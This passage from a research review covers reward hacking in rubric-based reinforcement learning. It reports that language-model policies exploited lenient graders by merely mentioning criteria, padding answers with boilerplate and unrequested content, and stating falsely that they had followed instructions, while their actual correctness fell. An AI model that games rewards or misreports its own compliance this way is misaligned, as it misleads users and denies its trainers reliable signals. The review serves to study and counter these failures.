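By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the new credit from the weak grader was for content that no panel member accepted. The strong grader also gave undeserved credit throughout, but the policy did not get better at obtaining it.

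The exploitation rate can rise because the policy makes more false gains or because it makes fewer real ones. If a policy makes 61 real gains and 39 false ones in one interval, then 21 real and 39 false in a later one, the rate rises from 39% to 65% even though the number of false gains stays the same. Both changes seem to have happened here, because the number of wrongly credited criteria grew and the panel's score stopped improving.

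The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The table's last column gives the panel's score for the policy trained with the weak grader, on the separate set of 300 medical prompts.

| Training step | HealthBench, weak training grader | HealthBench, strong training grader | Panel score, weak training grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.246 |
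| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.365 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 | 0.369 |
| 400 | 0.280 | 0.313 | 0.365 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 | 0.360 |

When the policy was trained with the weak grader, its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. With the strong grader, the score rose until about step 350 and stayed near its peak. The weak grader was still useful, since the policy trained with it finished well above its starting point and the two runs were level at step 50. But the weak grader's own scores kept rising almost to the end, so they couldn't be used to tell when to stop training.

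Larger policies did not avoid the problem. The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak grader on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these policies higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Under the simple model, a policy that succeeds more often should get a smaller share of undeserved credit. The discrepancy may be because the exploitation rate covers only new credit. Larger policies may already meet the easier criteria, leaving the ones that they too usually fail.

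In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer policies. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policies on benchmarks not used in training. For the 8-billion-parameter policy on hard HealthBench questions, the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science questions, the score from Sonnet fell 21.5 points from its peak. This confirmation is not fully independent, because both studies come from Scale AI and use the same weak grader and the same collection of training rubrics.

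Smaller policies got more undeserved credit in these runs. Late in medical training, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Sonnet rejected was 40% for the 8-billion-parameter policy, 47% for the 4-billion one and 58% for the smallest. That fits the simple model, in which a policy that rarely succeeds gets most of its reward from mentions. Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that any one shortcut was rewarded less reliably. On science questions, this raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's late score by up to 7 points, but the score still fell well below its peak.

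### A warning signal that needs no second grader

Three frontier models are too expensive for many developers to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning signal in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, had it write ten answers to each test prompt, and calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. They call the result the self-internalization gap:

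gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with the rubric)

The gap is negative on average, and it moves toward zero as the policy's unaided answers become more like the ones it writes with the rubric in view. The answers written with the rubric are much better. Even before training, the policy earned about 75% of the medical points from the panel when it could see the criteria, compared with 25% when it could not.

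In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and came nearest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak grader, the gap stalled or reversed partway through, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop training. Longer answers don't explain this result. In medicine, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak grader and 2.8 times as long with the strong one, but the gap kept closing only with the strong one.

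However, the signal measures only whether the policy is still moving toward the answers it would give with the rubric in view, not whether those answers are true. If the policy would state an outdated dose with or without the rubric, the gap would not reveal the error.

The researchers trained each of the four configurations only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. Their reference is a panel of models, which may share blind spots with the training graders. The strong grader may also apply criteria more as the panel does than as medical experts do, which could explain part of its lower exploitation rates. The HealthBench scores make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, although they too come from a model.

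### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which mistakes a grader makes or what score the answers deserve. To avoid this problem, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a testbed called CHERRL, described in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One grader scores each answer against the rubric. Another adds a bonus when it finds a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise of the answer itself. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

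They tried four features on each of two data sets, with a 4-billion-parameter policy. In six of the eight runs, the total kept rising while the ordinary rubric score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

The policy began to exploit the bonus between step 68 and step 478, depending on the run. It started sooner when good answers already tended to contain the feature, probably because ordinary training was making the feature more common anyway. If this pattern holds for real graders, a policy should discover very early that it gets credit for mentioning a criterion's topic, since almost every answer that fulfils the criterion also mentions the topic. CHERRL can't show how often real graders have such biases, because the researchers chose both the features and the size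 of the bonus.

### Answers that claim to comply

A policy can also earn credit by stating that it has followed the instructions. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several graders and tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. One of the graders, Rubric-ARM, reads two answers and picks the one that meets the rubric better. The policy trained with it ended 133 of its answers with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these explicitly claimed that the answer followed the instructions. Before training, the numbers were 10 and 1.

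Actual compliance got worse, as the share of prompts on which the policy followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. On another test, it broke 63% of the rules about capital letters, up from 4% before training. Some of the failures came from the added text itself. The score rose by 12 points when the IFEval check also accepted answers that passed without their first or last line or their bold type.

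The problem would not have shown up on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to open-ended requests. The same policy gained 9.1 points there, although the gain fell to 2.5 points after a correction for style.

Liu and Wang's grader can run short programs, for example to count words, and claiming compliance doesn't change the count. Policies trained with this grader claimed compliance in at most 2 answers. Running programs may not be the only reason for the difference, because the grader also scores each answer separately. A third grader, Rubric-RM, compares answers in pairs and can't run programs, yet the policy trained with it claimed compliance only once.

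A year earlier, He, Li and colleagues at Meta (2025) reported the same behavior in *AdvancedIF*. Their policy, Llama 4 Maverick, added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. They trained the grader on expert verdicts, which raised its F1 agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one against features such as long self-evaluations that clutter the answer and one against a cut-off last sentence. They say these criteria solved the problem, but they support this with examples, not counts.

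He and colleagues also changed how the verdicts were combined, rewarding the policy only if the grader marked every criterion as met. In the simple model, this rule greatly reduces the reward for merely mentioning criteria. If a rubric has seven criteria and the grader's errors are independent, an answer that only mentions everything passes 2.8% of the time (0.6⁷), whereas a fully correct one passes 70% of the time (0.95⁷). The policy met every criterion on 58.1% of test prompts after this training, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met. However, the all-or-nothing rule did worse on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and a policy that almost never met every criterion would learn little from it.

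### When can a developer trust the reward?

The most important condition for a reliable reward is that the grader seldom gives credit for a mere mention. A general agreement score is a poor test of this, as Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, when they trained Qwen3 policies on HealthBench and on *PRBench*'s legal and financial tasks. On hard HealthBench questions, two of their graders had nearly the same F1 agreement with three frontier models, about 0.76. One, Gemma 4 26B, produced one of the best policies. The other, Qwen3 8B, graded a policy that started as a copy of itself, and that policy ended up worse than before training. The paper does not identify the cause, but the grader and the policy may have made the same mistakes. A more direct test is to plant on-topic errors in the policy's own answers and count how often the grader gives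 credit.

Meeting this condition doesn't have to be expensive. In the same experiments, grading 1,000 tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Policies trained with Gemma scored on average only 1 point below those trained with the best grader in each comparison. This doesn't contradict the damage that GPT-4o-mini did, because a cheap recent model can grade much better than a cheap old one. But Plesner and colleagues had the frontier models score the trained policies with the same kind of rubric, so the results would not reveal harm that the rubrics don't cover.

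The policy also has to meet the criteria reasonably often, or there will be little correct content to reward. The smallest Qwen3 policies received a larger share of undeserved credit, which supports this, although the runs with 7 to 32 billion parameters did not show the same trend. Before training, a developer can measure how often the policy meets each criterion and leave out prompts on which it almost never does.

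A lenient reward is safer when an answer must meet most of the task's requirements to pass the checker. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs through. The share of accepted programs that were faulty did not grow during training in any of three model families. To be accepted, a program has to run and pass the available tests, whereas an answer can mention a dose without containing anything correct. Even so, in one run, close to half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs.

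Finally, someone has to check correctness independently during training, because the share of correct answers can fall while the reward rises. If the grader accepts 60% of answers and a fifth of those are wrong, 48% of all answers are correct. If acceptance rises to 70% but two fifths of the accepted answers are wrong, only 42% are correct.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved that the training record alone can't reveal such a decline. They compare a case where all the accepted answers are correct with one where some are wrong but the grader gives the same verdicts. Because training uses only the verdicts, both cases produce the same record, and no program that reads only the record can distinguish them. The self-internalization gap can still be a useful warning, but guaranteeing detection requires correctness labels from outside the training loop, such as experts'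 judgments on a sample of accepted answers.

The experts must judge whether those answers are correct, not whether they meet the rubric, because a criterion such as "discusses dosing" would require them to pass an answer even if its dose is wrong.

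## Can a rubric reward mere mention even when the grader makes no mistake?

A whole rubric can have the same weakness as the criterion "discusses dosing" if it gives nearly all its points for including things and few for avoiding errors.

### Better with the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this weakness in their medical run with the strong grader by comparing the policy's answers from before and after training. The three models on the reference panel judged the answers twice. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged without it.

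The two methods often disagreed about the same prompt. The trained policy won with the rubric but lost without it on 304 (70%) of the 432 prompts where neither method produced a tie.

When the graders had no rubric, they rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, whose rubrics the policy had not trained on.

| Quality | Own prompts: before | After | HealthBench: before | After |
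|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the researchers' own prompts, completeness rose by 1.07 points and every other score fell, including factual correctness by 0.85 points and conciseness by almost three. All three graders scored completeness higher and correctness lower, but by different amounts. Correctness fell by 1.11 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader and by only 0.55 with Claude Opus 4.6.

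Grading errors explain part of the decline. In the medical run, the overall rating given without the rubric fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The better grader cut the decline by more than half in both subjects but did not eliminate it.

### What the policy learned to include

The next table shows the share of available points that the policy earned on each kind of criterion, according to the panel.

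| Kind of criterion | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Topic mention | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| List | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific assertion | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Safety disclaimer | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Verified correctness | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Constraint | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

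Scores rose most on criteria that ask for safety disclaimers, which a policy can often satisfy with one standard sentence, and next most on criteria that ask for a topic to be mentioned. Scores rose less on criteria that require specific assertions, but these carry about half of the weight, so they account for nearly half of the total gain. The policy was therefore adding required facts as well as boilerplate.

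Among the absence criteria, only constraints got worse. Verified correctness improved slightly, even though ratings for factual correctness were lower. The two measures may differ because only some rubrics have a criterion of this kind.

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and answers contained more factual claims, including more false ones. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was unrelated to how many presence criteria an answer met (−0.01), so these answers seem to contain more errors because they make more claims.

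### Are the longer answers really worse?

The answer depends partly on how the graders were told to score correctness. Their instructions assigned 5 points to an answer with one or two false claims and 3 points to one with three or four. On that scale, losing 0.85 points corresponds to slightly less than one extra false claim per answer, in a text almost three times as long. The graders were also told to score a long list with several mistakes lower than a shorter answer without any.

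Counting errors is defensible in medicine, because a wrong dose can harm a patient no matter how many true statements surround it. But the instructions favored short answers, and a reader who wants a thorough overview might prefer the trained policy's answers. No physicians compared the answers. The same three models gave opposite verdicts when told to look for different things, so neither verdict can be assumed correct.

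The result was weaker on HealthBench. Excluding ties, graders without a rubric preferred the untrained policy on 57% of prompts, compared with 82% on the researchers' own prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's larger share of absence criteria. But that larger share can't explain the ratings given without a rubric, because HealthBench's criteria influenced neither the training nor those ratings. More likely, the result was weaker because answers to HealthBench questions grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

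Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They did not train a second policy on rubrics with more weight on errors, so they can't show that the balance of the criteria caused the decline.

### Making up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a different explanation by changing how the reward combines the criteria. When a reward adds up points, a policy can miss the most important decision and make up the lost points with unrequested advice.

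One training prompt in the study comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. An answer that lists no urgent warning signs loses 10 points, but it can earn 15 by stating that the pain followed the accident (8 points) and mentioning whiplash (7 points). Those two statements take almost no clinical reasoning, unlike recognizing an emergency.

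The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the question-specific criteria, and appropriateness is the score on the shared criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

With ordinary additive scoring, average coverage over three training runs rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while average appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

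The researchers had a model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups to stop the policy from trading one criterion for another. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. The car accident rubric has groups for recognizing an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that doesn't recommend urgent care loses all 59 points for recognizing an emergency.

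If the chances of meeting the criteria are independent, the value of meeting one of them is

value of one criterion = weight of its group × chance that the answer meets all the others in the group

Under additive scoring, meeting one of three 5-point criteria always adds 5 points. If the three are grouped so that the policy earns the 15 points only by meeting all of them, meeting one adds an average of 0.6 points when the policy has a 20% chance of meeting each of the other two (15 × 0.2 × 0.2), and 12.15 points when that chance is 90%. Grouping therefore removes most of the reward for meeting an easy criterion alone and increases the reward for completing a nearly finished group.

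The researchers tried this with the criteria's original wording. Their full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group of criteria as a short description and adds a condition that makes the group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

### What each reward pays for

Before training the policy, the researchers edited its answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale.

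| Edit | Additive scoring | Groups, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under additive scoring, responses gained points for naming a specific item but not for naming the topic alone. They gained much more, 22.7 points, for adding relevant content that nobody requested. The reward therefore encouraged padding with real information even more than empty mentions.

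Deleting the key advice lowered scores by less than a point, and grouping the original criteria did not change that. Many of the untrained answers may already have failed the relevant group and so had no points to lose there.

In science, edits that named an item did not detectably raise the reward, and 195 of 300 left it unchanged. The science rubrics require things like deriving a threshold energy, which an answer can't do by naming a term.

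### Changing the scoring but not the criteria

The researchers then trained policies with different rewards. The last column shows how much of the 28.1-point loss in appropriateness each change recovered.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 26.6 | 54.1 | |
| Additive scoring | 32.1 | 26.0 | |
| Groups, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 32% |
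| One overall score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 | 38% |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 38% |
| Additive scoring, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 | 4% |
| Additive scoring, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | none |

Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. A single score for the whole rubric did at least as well, so requiring every criterion in a group to be met is not essential. Both approaches seem to help because no criterion earns points entirely on its own.

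The researchers halved the maximum length, which made answers 42% shorter but barely helped. Each criterion still earned points separately, so training still rewarded the policy for collecting easy points, only in less space. Length may still matter, since these answers were more than twice as long as the untrained policy's. But ProRubric's answers were even longer, at 9,800 characters against 6,800, and scored almost ten points higher on appropriateness.

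The training data was not the cause either, because training the same starting model to imitate RubricHub's example answers raised appropriateness to 66.3. Each example was the answer with the highest rubric score out of six attempts. Selecting answers with a rubric can therefore work even where training a policy to maximize the rubric score does harm, although imitation reduced performance on some tests outside this task.

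Even with ProRubric, the policy's appropriateness score remained 17 points below its starting level. The groups' scores are still added together, so the policy can compensate for failing one group by completing another.

### How much of this is the rubric's fault?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem mainly to additive scoring, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues emphasize what the rubrics leave out. An experiment in the newer study supports both explanations. The researchers kept additive scoring but added a heavily weighted criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as with grouping. With both ProRubric and the extra criterion, it reached 43.1.

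The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria used to measure success. But it shows that adding a missing requirement can help without changing the scoring formula.

Grader errors probably contributed too. A grader from the same family as the one used in training passed many answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. This happened on 27.5% of the positive physician criteria before training and on 44% to 46% after it. The comparison between scoring methods is still informative because the training grader stayed the same. However, the full 28-point loss can't be attributed to the rubric alone.

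DeepSeek-V4-Pro is itself an imperfect grader, with a balanced F1 of 0.62 on HealthBench's grader test, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. So the researchers also had two models compare answers without a rubric. In the medical comparisons, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained policy 66% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it 94%.

In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained policy in 1% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. The trained policy's science answers were more complete but less focused, and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra material worth the length. In writing, both graders overwhelmingly preferred the trained policy. So additive scoring doesn't make answers worse in every field, and whether a longer answer is worse can depend on the grader.

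None of these tests counts false statements, such as a wrong dose. They show a different failure, in which a policy covers more of the rubric but buries or misses the right decision.

### The same argument about medical students

Additive scoring can also distort comparisons between models and people. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd raises this objection to a 2026 study in *Science*, where a model scored 89% on a set of patient-management cases and physicians scored 34%. One question, on investigating unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, as does screening for food insecurity, and there is no penalty for listing unnecessary tests. A model that lists everything will therefore outscore a physician who names only the most useful tests.

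The objection is plausible, but the letter does not rescore the answers with a penalty for unnecessary tests, so the size of the effect is unknown. The physicians' scores also came from an earlier publication, and other differences between the two studies may explain part of the gap.

Medical educators have debated this problem for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students perform a clinical task at each of several stations. An examiner can tick off actions on a checklist or give an overall rating. A checklist can give more ticks to a student who asks everything than to an experienced doctor who needs only a few well-chosen questions.

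The best-known evidence against checklists comes from a 1999 study by Hodges and colleagues with two psychiatry exam stations. It led many educators to believe that overall ratings rise with expertise but checklist scores do not. Wood and Pugh later tested this on 27 stations that internal medicine residents took in their first to fourth years of training. Only one station showed this pattern, while at 13 stations both kinds of score rose equally with training. Wood and Pugh conclude that examiners should choose between the methods based on the exam's purpose.

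This is good evidence that a checklist can measure skill in people who are only trying to treat the patient. It is less reassuring for training, because a checklist that ranks residents well could still become misleading once a model is trained to score well on it.

In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the checklist scores of 144 participants correlated at only 0.19 with examiners' overall ratings, and did not correlate significantly with a knowledge test. This is poor evidence that the checklist rewarded thoroughness over skill, because the checklist was also unreliable, and an unreliable score can't correlate strongly with anything. In other studies, checklists and ratings have usually agreed much more closely.

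The choice of items also matters. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, cite earlier research on physical examinations, which found that scores generalized better when the checklist contained only items that help distinguish between competing diagnoses, rather than everything a thorough examiner might do. Homer, Fuller and colleagues write in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* that checklists have since moved beyond yes-or-no items toward key features and "chunked" items, which can carry different weights.

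## What makes a grader check correctness as well as presence?

Even with well-chosen criteria, a grader must be able to tell correct statements from wrong ones. Developers can help it do this in several ways, but each addresses only some of the causes of undeserved credit. For example, a stricter prompt won't help a grader that doesn't know the correct adrenaline dose, and looking up the dose won't help if the criterion is only "discusses dosing".

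### Scoring a false statement below silence

The GAMUT benchmark, by Chen and colleagues at Meta, scores a false statement lower than an omission. Its formula subtracts two points for each contradiction and counts it as two checks, while an omission earns nothing and counts as one. A statement that is broadly right but too vague, such as a plant's genus without its species, earns half a point.

Suppose two answers each get six of ten equally important checks right. The first omits the remaining four, and the second makes a false statement on each of them. Scoring by the share of checks met gives both answers 0.6. Under GAMUT's formula, the result depends on what the grader notices.

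| Answer | Verdicts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out four points | 6 met, 4 missing | 6 ÷ 10 | 0.60 |
| Gets four points wrong, and the grader catches all four | 6 met, 4 contradicted | (6 − 8) ÷ (6 + 8) | −0.14 |
| Same answer, but the grader catches two and credits two | 8 met, 2 contradicted | (8 − 4) ÷ (8 + 4) | 0.33 |
| Same answer, but the grader catches one and credits three | 9 met, 1 contradicted | (9 − 2) ÷ (9 + 2) | 0.64 |
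| Same answer, but the grader calls all four errors partially met | 6 met, 4 partially met | (6 + 2) ÷ 10 | 0.80 |

The penalty therefore works only if the grader detects the contradictions. If it detects only one of the four, the answer with false statements scores higher than the one that omits them.

The last row is possible because GAMUT's grading prompt covers wrong details in two places. In the first, an answer "partially meets" a criterion if it touches on the topic "but with wrong specifics or insufficient detail". In the second, wrong dates and wrong people are listed as contradictions. A grader could reasonably give "5 mg" half credit under the first passage or penalize it under the second.

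Even so, the penalty changes how models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro meets 52.1% of GAMUT's checks and Claude Opus 4.8 only 45.3%, but Opus scores higher (53.1 against 51.8). Opus contradicts 2.6% of the checks, compared with Gemini's 5.9%. If contradictions were penalized no more than omissions, Gemini would lead by about 58 to 52 with all checks pooled.

The choice of grader affects the scores more than the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all 14 models identically, while the weaker Qwen3-VL 235B gave scores 4 to 11 points higher. The identical rankings don't show how many contradictions any grader missed.

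*V-Rubrics* (2026), which describes a method for training models that answer questions about images, uses a harsher penalty. If the grader confirms an error that the rubric lists as a pitfall, the answer loses its credit for the final result and for every positive criterion. Correct details then can't make up for the error, but a good answer also loses this credit if the grader confirms an error that isn't there. The grader sees the answer and the criterion but not the image, so it can recognize a visual mistake only if the criterion describes what the image shows.

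### Noticing that the content is missing

Graders often fail to notice that required content is missing, which is easier than spotting a wrong dose. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers from training that had received credit and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit removed everything a particular criterion required and kept the generic statements, and the other did the reverse. Two graders then judged the edited answers.

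| Grader | Still credited without the required content | Still credited without generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

GPT-4o-mini took away little more credit when an answer lost exactly what the criterion asked for than when it lost filler. A grader needs no medical training to see that a statement is absent, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain much of this. Some of the answers may not have deserved credit in the first place, leaving little to delete, but crediting them would also mean the grader had misread them.

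Vague criteria can also lead a grader to credit an answer that only mentions the right topic. In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gives it credit. A criterion worded "considers the patient's location" would make this mistake more likely than one worded "asks for the patient's location".

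One method makes the grader give each criterion three scores from 0 to 1. "Satisfaction" is whether the answer does what the criterion requires, "coverage" is whether it contains the required information or action, and "support" is whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up. The criterion's final score is the lowest of the three. For example, if a criterion requires a specific dose and 5 mg is wrong, "inject the right dose" should fail on coverage because it gives no dose, while "inject 5 mg" should pass on coverage but fail on satisfaction.

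All three scores still come from the grader, so Fan and Yoon add a check by a second model. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, uses the policy's text to answer multiple-choice questions about the facts in the rubric's reference answer. They keep only questions that it can't answer without that text. For the anaphylaxis example, such a question might offer four doses. If the policy's text recommended "the right dose", the small model would have to guess, and if it recommended 5 mg, the small model would pick the wrong option. Neither model has to know the dose, because the answer key contains it.

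The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research abstracts, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points compared with training on an ordinary grader. The gains on hard HealthBench questions were smaller, at 2.5 to 3.2 points. These gains can't be attributed to the three scores alone, because the method also rewrites vague criteria, gives more weight to criteria the policy often fails, and pairs each prompt with a version in which one important fact has changed.

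### Telling the grader to be strict

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Peng and colleagues tested two versions of such a sentence with six graders on a fifth of RuVerBench. The strict version told graders to say "yes" only if the answer explicitly and completely met the criterion, and "no" if the content was implicit, ambiguous or partial. The flexible version told them to accept any wording with the same meaning. The table shows how many points each version raised or lowered balanced accuracy.

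| Grader | Research reports: strict | Research reports: flexible | Coding logs: strict | Coding logs: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −4.0 | +1.8 | −9.2 | −2.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | −2.9 | +2.4 | −4.6 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.5 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +1.0 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.6 | −2.5 | +8.5 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.4 | −0.7 | +11.8 | −5.2 |

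Telling graders to be strict helped in only five of the twelve cases, and the large gains were for the two weakest graders on the coding logs, perhaps because they had been accepting too much. A grader that is already careful has fewer false positives to correct, and the same instruction can make it reject answers that deserve credit, as some strict prompts did in Naik and colleagues' study of proofs.

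The exact numbers are uncertain because the test was small. Only 145 of the 843 coding criteria are unmet, so a representative fifth would contain about 29 unmet criteria. Changing the verdict on one of them would move the score by nearly two points.

A developer should try a strict prompt on labeled answers before using it. The prompt adds almost nothing to the cost of grading, but it can only make the grader read more carefully. A grader that wrongly treats 5 mg as the right dose can still judge an answer of 5 mg to be explicit and complete.

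### Asking for a quotation

Having a grader quote the passage that earns the credit is another way to make it look at the text. *SoK* proposes this for legal exams, with a program that checks whether the quoted words occur in the answer. If they don't, the system grades the answer again or sends it to the examiner.

The check is reliable and takes little computation, but it shows only that the quoted words appear in the answer. If a student writes "Never inject 500 micrograms", the grader can quote "inject 500 micrograms" and the program will confirm it. It would also confirm "Inject 5 mg" if the student had written that. *SoK* points out that the program can't determine what a passage means in context or whether it justifies the points. A grader also can't quote anything to show that an answer has left something out, so it has to give a reason instead.

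*SoK* does not measure how many false positives the check prevents. The check should help most in cases like Fan and Yoon's deletion test, where a careful grader would find no relevant passage to quote, although a careless one could still quote a generic sentence. The quotation also saves a human reviewer from searching a long answer for the relevant passage.

### Running a program

A grader can check some criteria by running code instead of reading the answer. Liu and Wang's grader ReVeR, released in October 2026, decides for each criterion whether a computation can settle it. If so, it writes a short Python program, runs it on the answer and bases its verdict on the output. This works for word counts, forbidden terms, capital letters, valid file formats and arithmetic. ReVeR judges everything else, such as relevance or the quality of an argument, by reading.

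One test prompt asks for advice on choosing a college and requires the letter p to appear at least 15 times. One answer contains 16 and the other 13. ReVeR's program counted them correctly, and the grader preferred the answer with 16 in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, which can only read the answers, applied nearly the same rule but chose the answer with 13 every time, whichever answer was shown first.

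ReVeR awards one point for each strict requirement an answer meets. Its scores for looser qualities, such as vivid language, add up to less than one point, so good style can't make up for missing a strict requirement. A requirement counts as unmet if a program fails and the grader can't otherwise establish that the answer meets it.

The next table shows how often four graders picked the better of two answers. The first column of results covers instructions that a program can check, and the second covers questions that depend on knowledge.

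| Grader | Can run programs | Checkable instructions | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | yes | 70.7% | 51.3% |
| ReVeR, two versions trained from it | yes | 81.4–83.3% | 59.3–64.4% |
| Rubric-ARM, 8 billion parameters | no | 70.8% | 60.9% |
| RRM, 32 billion parameters | no | 60.2% | 69.5% |

Access to Python isn't enough, since the untrained model also had it and graded checkable instructions no better than a grader that only reads. After training on about 61,000 grading examples, ReVeR graded these instructions far better. However, the largest of the four models, which runs no programs, did best on knowledge questions.

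In the bicarbonate question from HealthBench-style training, a program can multiply 40 × 65 × 0.3 without error, but grading the answer also requires knowing that this is the right formula and that the patient should get only part of that amount at first. Lean has a similar limit in mathematics, since people still have to check the statement it proves.

### Looking up the facts

When a grader lacks a fact it needs, the most reliable source is a correct reference answer, but many questions don't have one. In that case, a developer can use web search, either to write the criteria before grading or to check the claims in the answer being graded.

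In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to research questions on the web and write long answers with citations. For about 5,000 of the roughly 9,000 training prompts, the system searched the web, and GPT-4.1 wrote grading criteria from the pages this search found. The other prompts came with rubrics. During training, GPT-4.1 also compared the model's answers and the pages the model had found, and added new criteria. Some rewarded useful information the rubric didn't yet cover, and others penalized bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate.

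The grader, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. It did not search, but the criteria already contained some of the necessary facts. This is efficient because the system searches once for each question and reuses the criteria for every answer.

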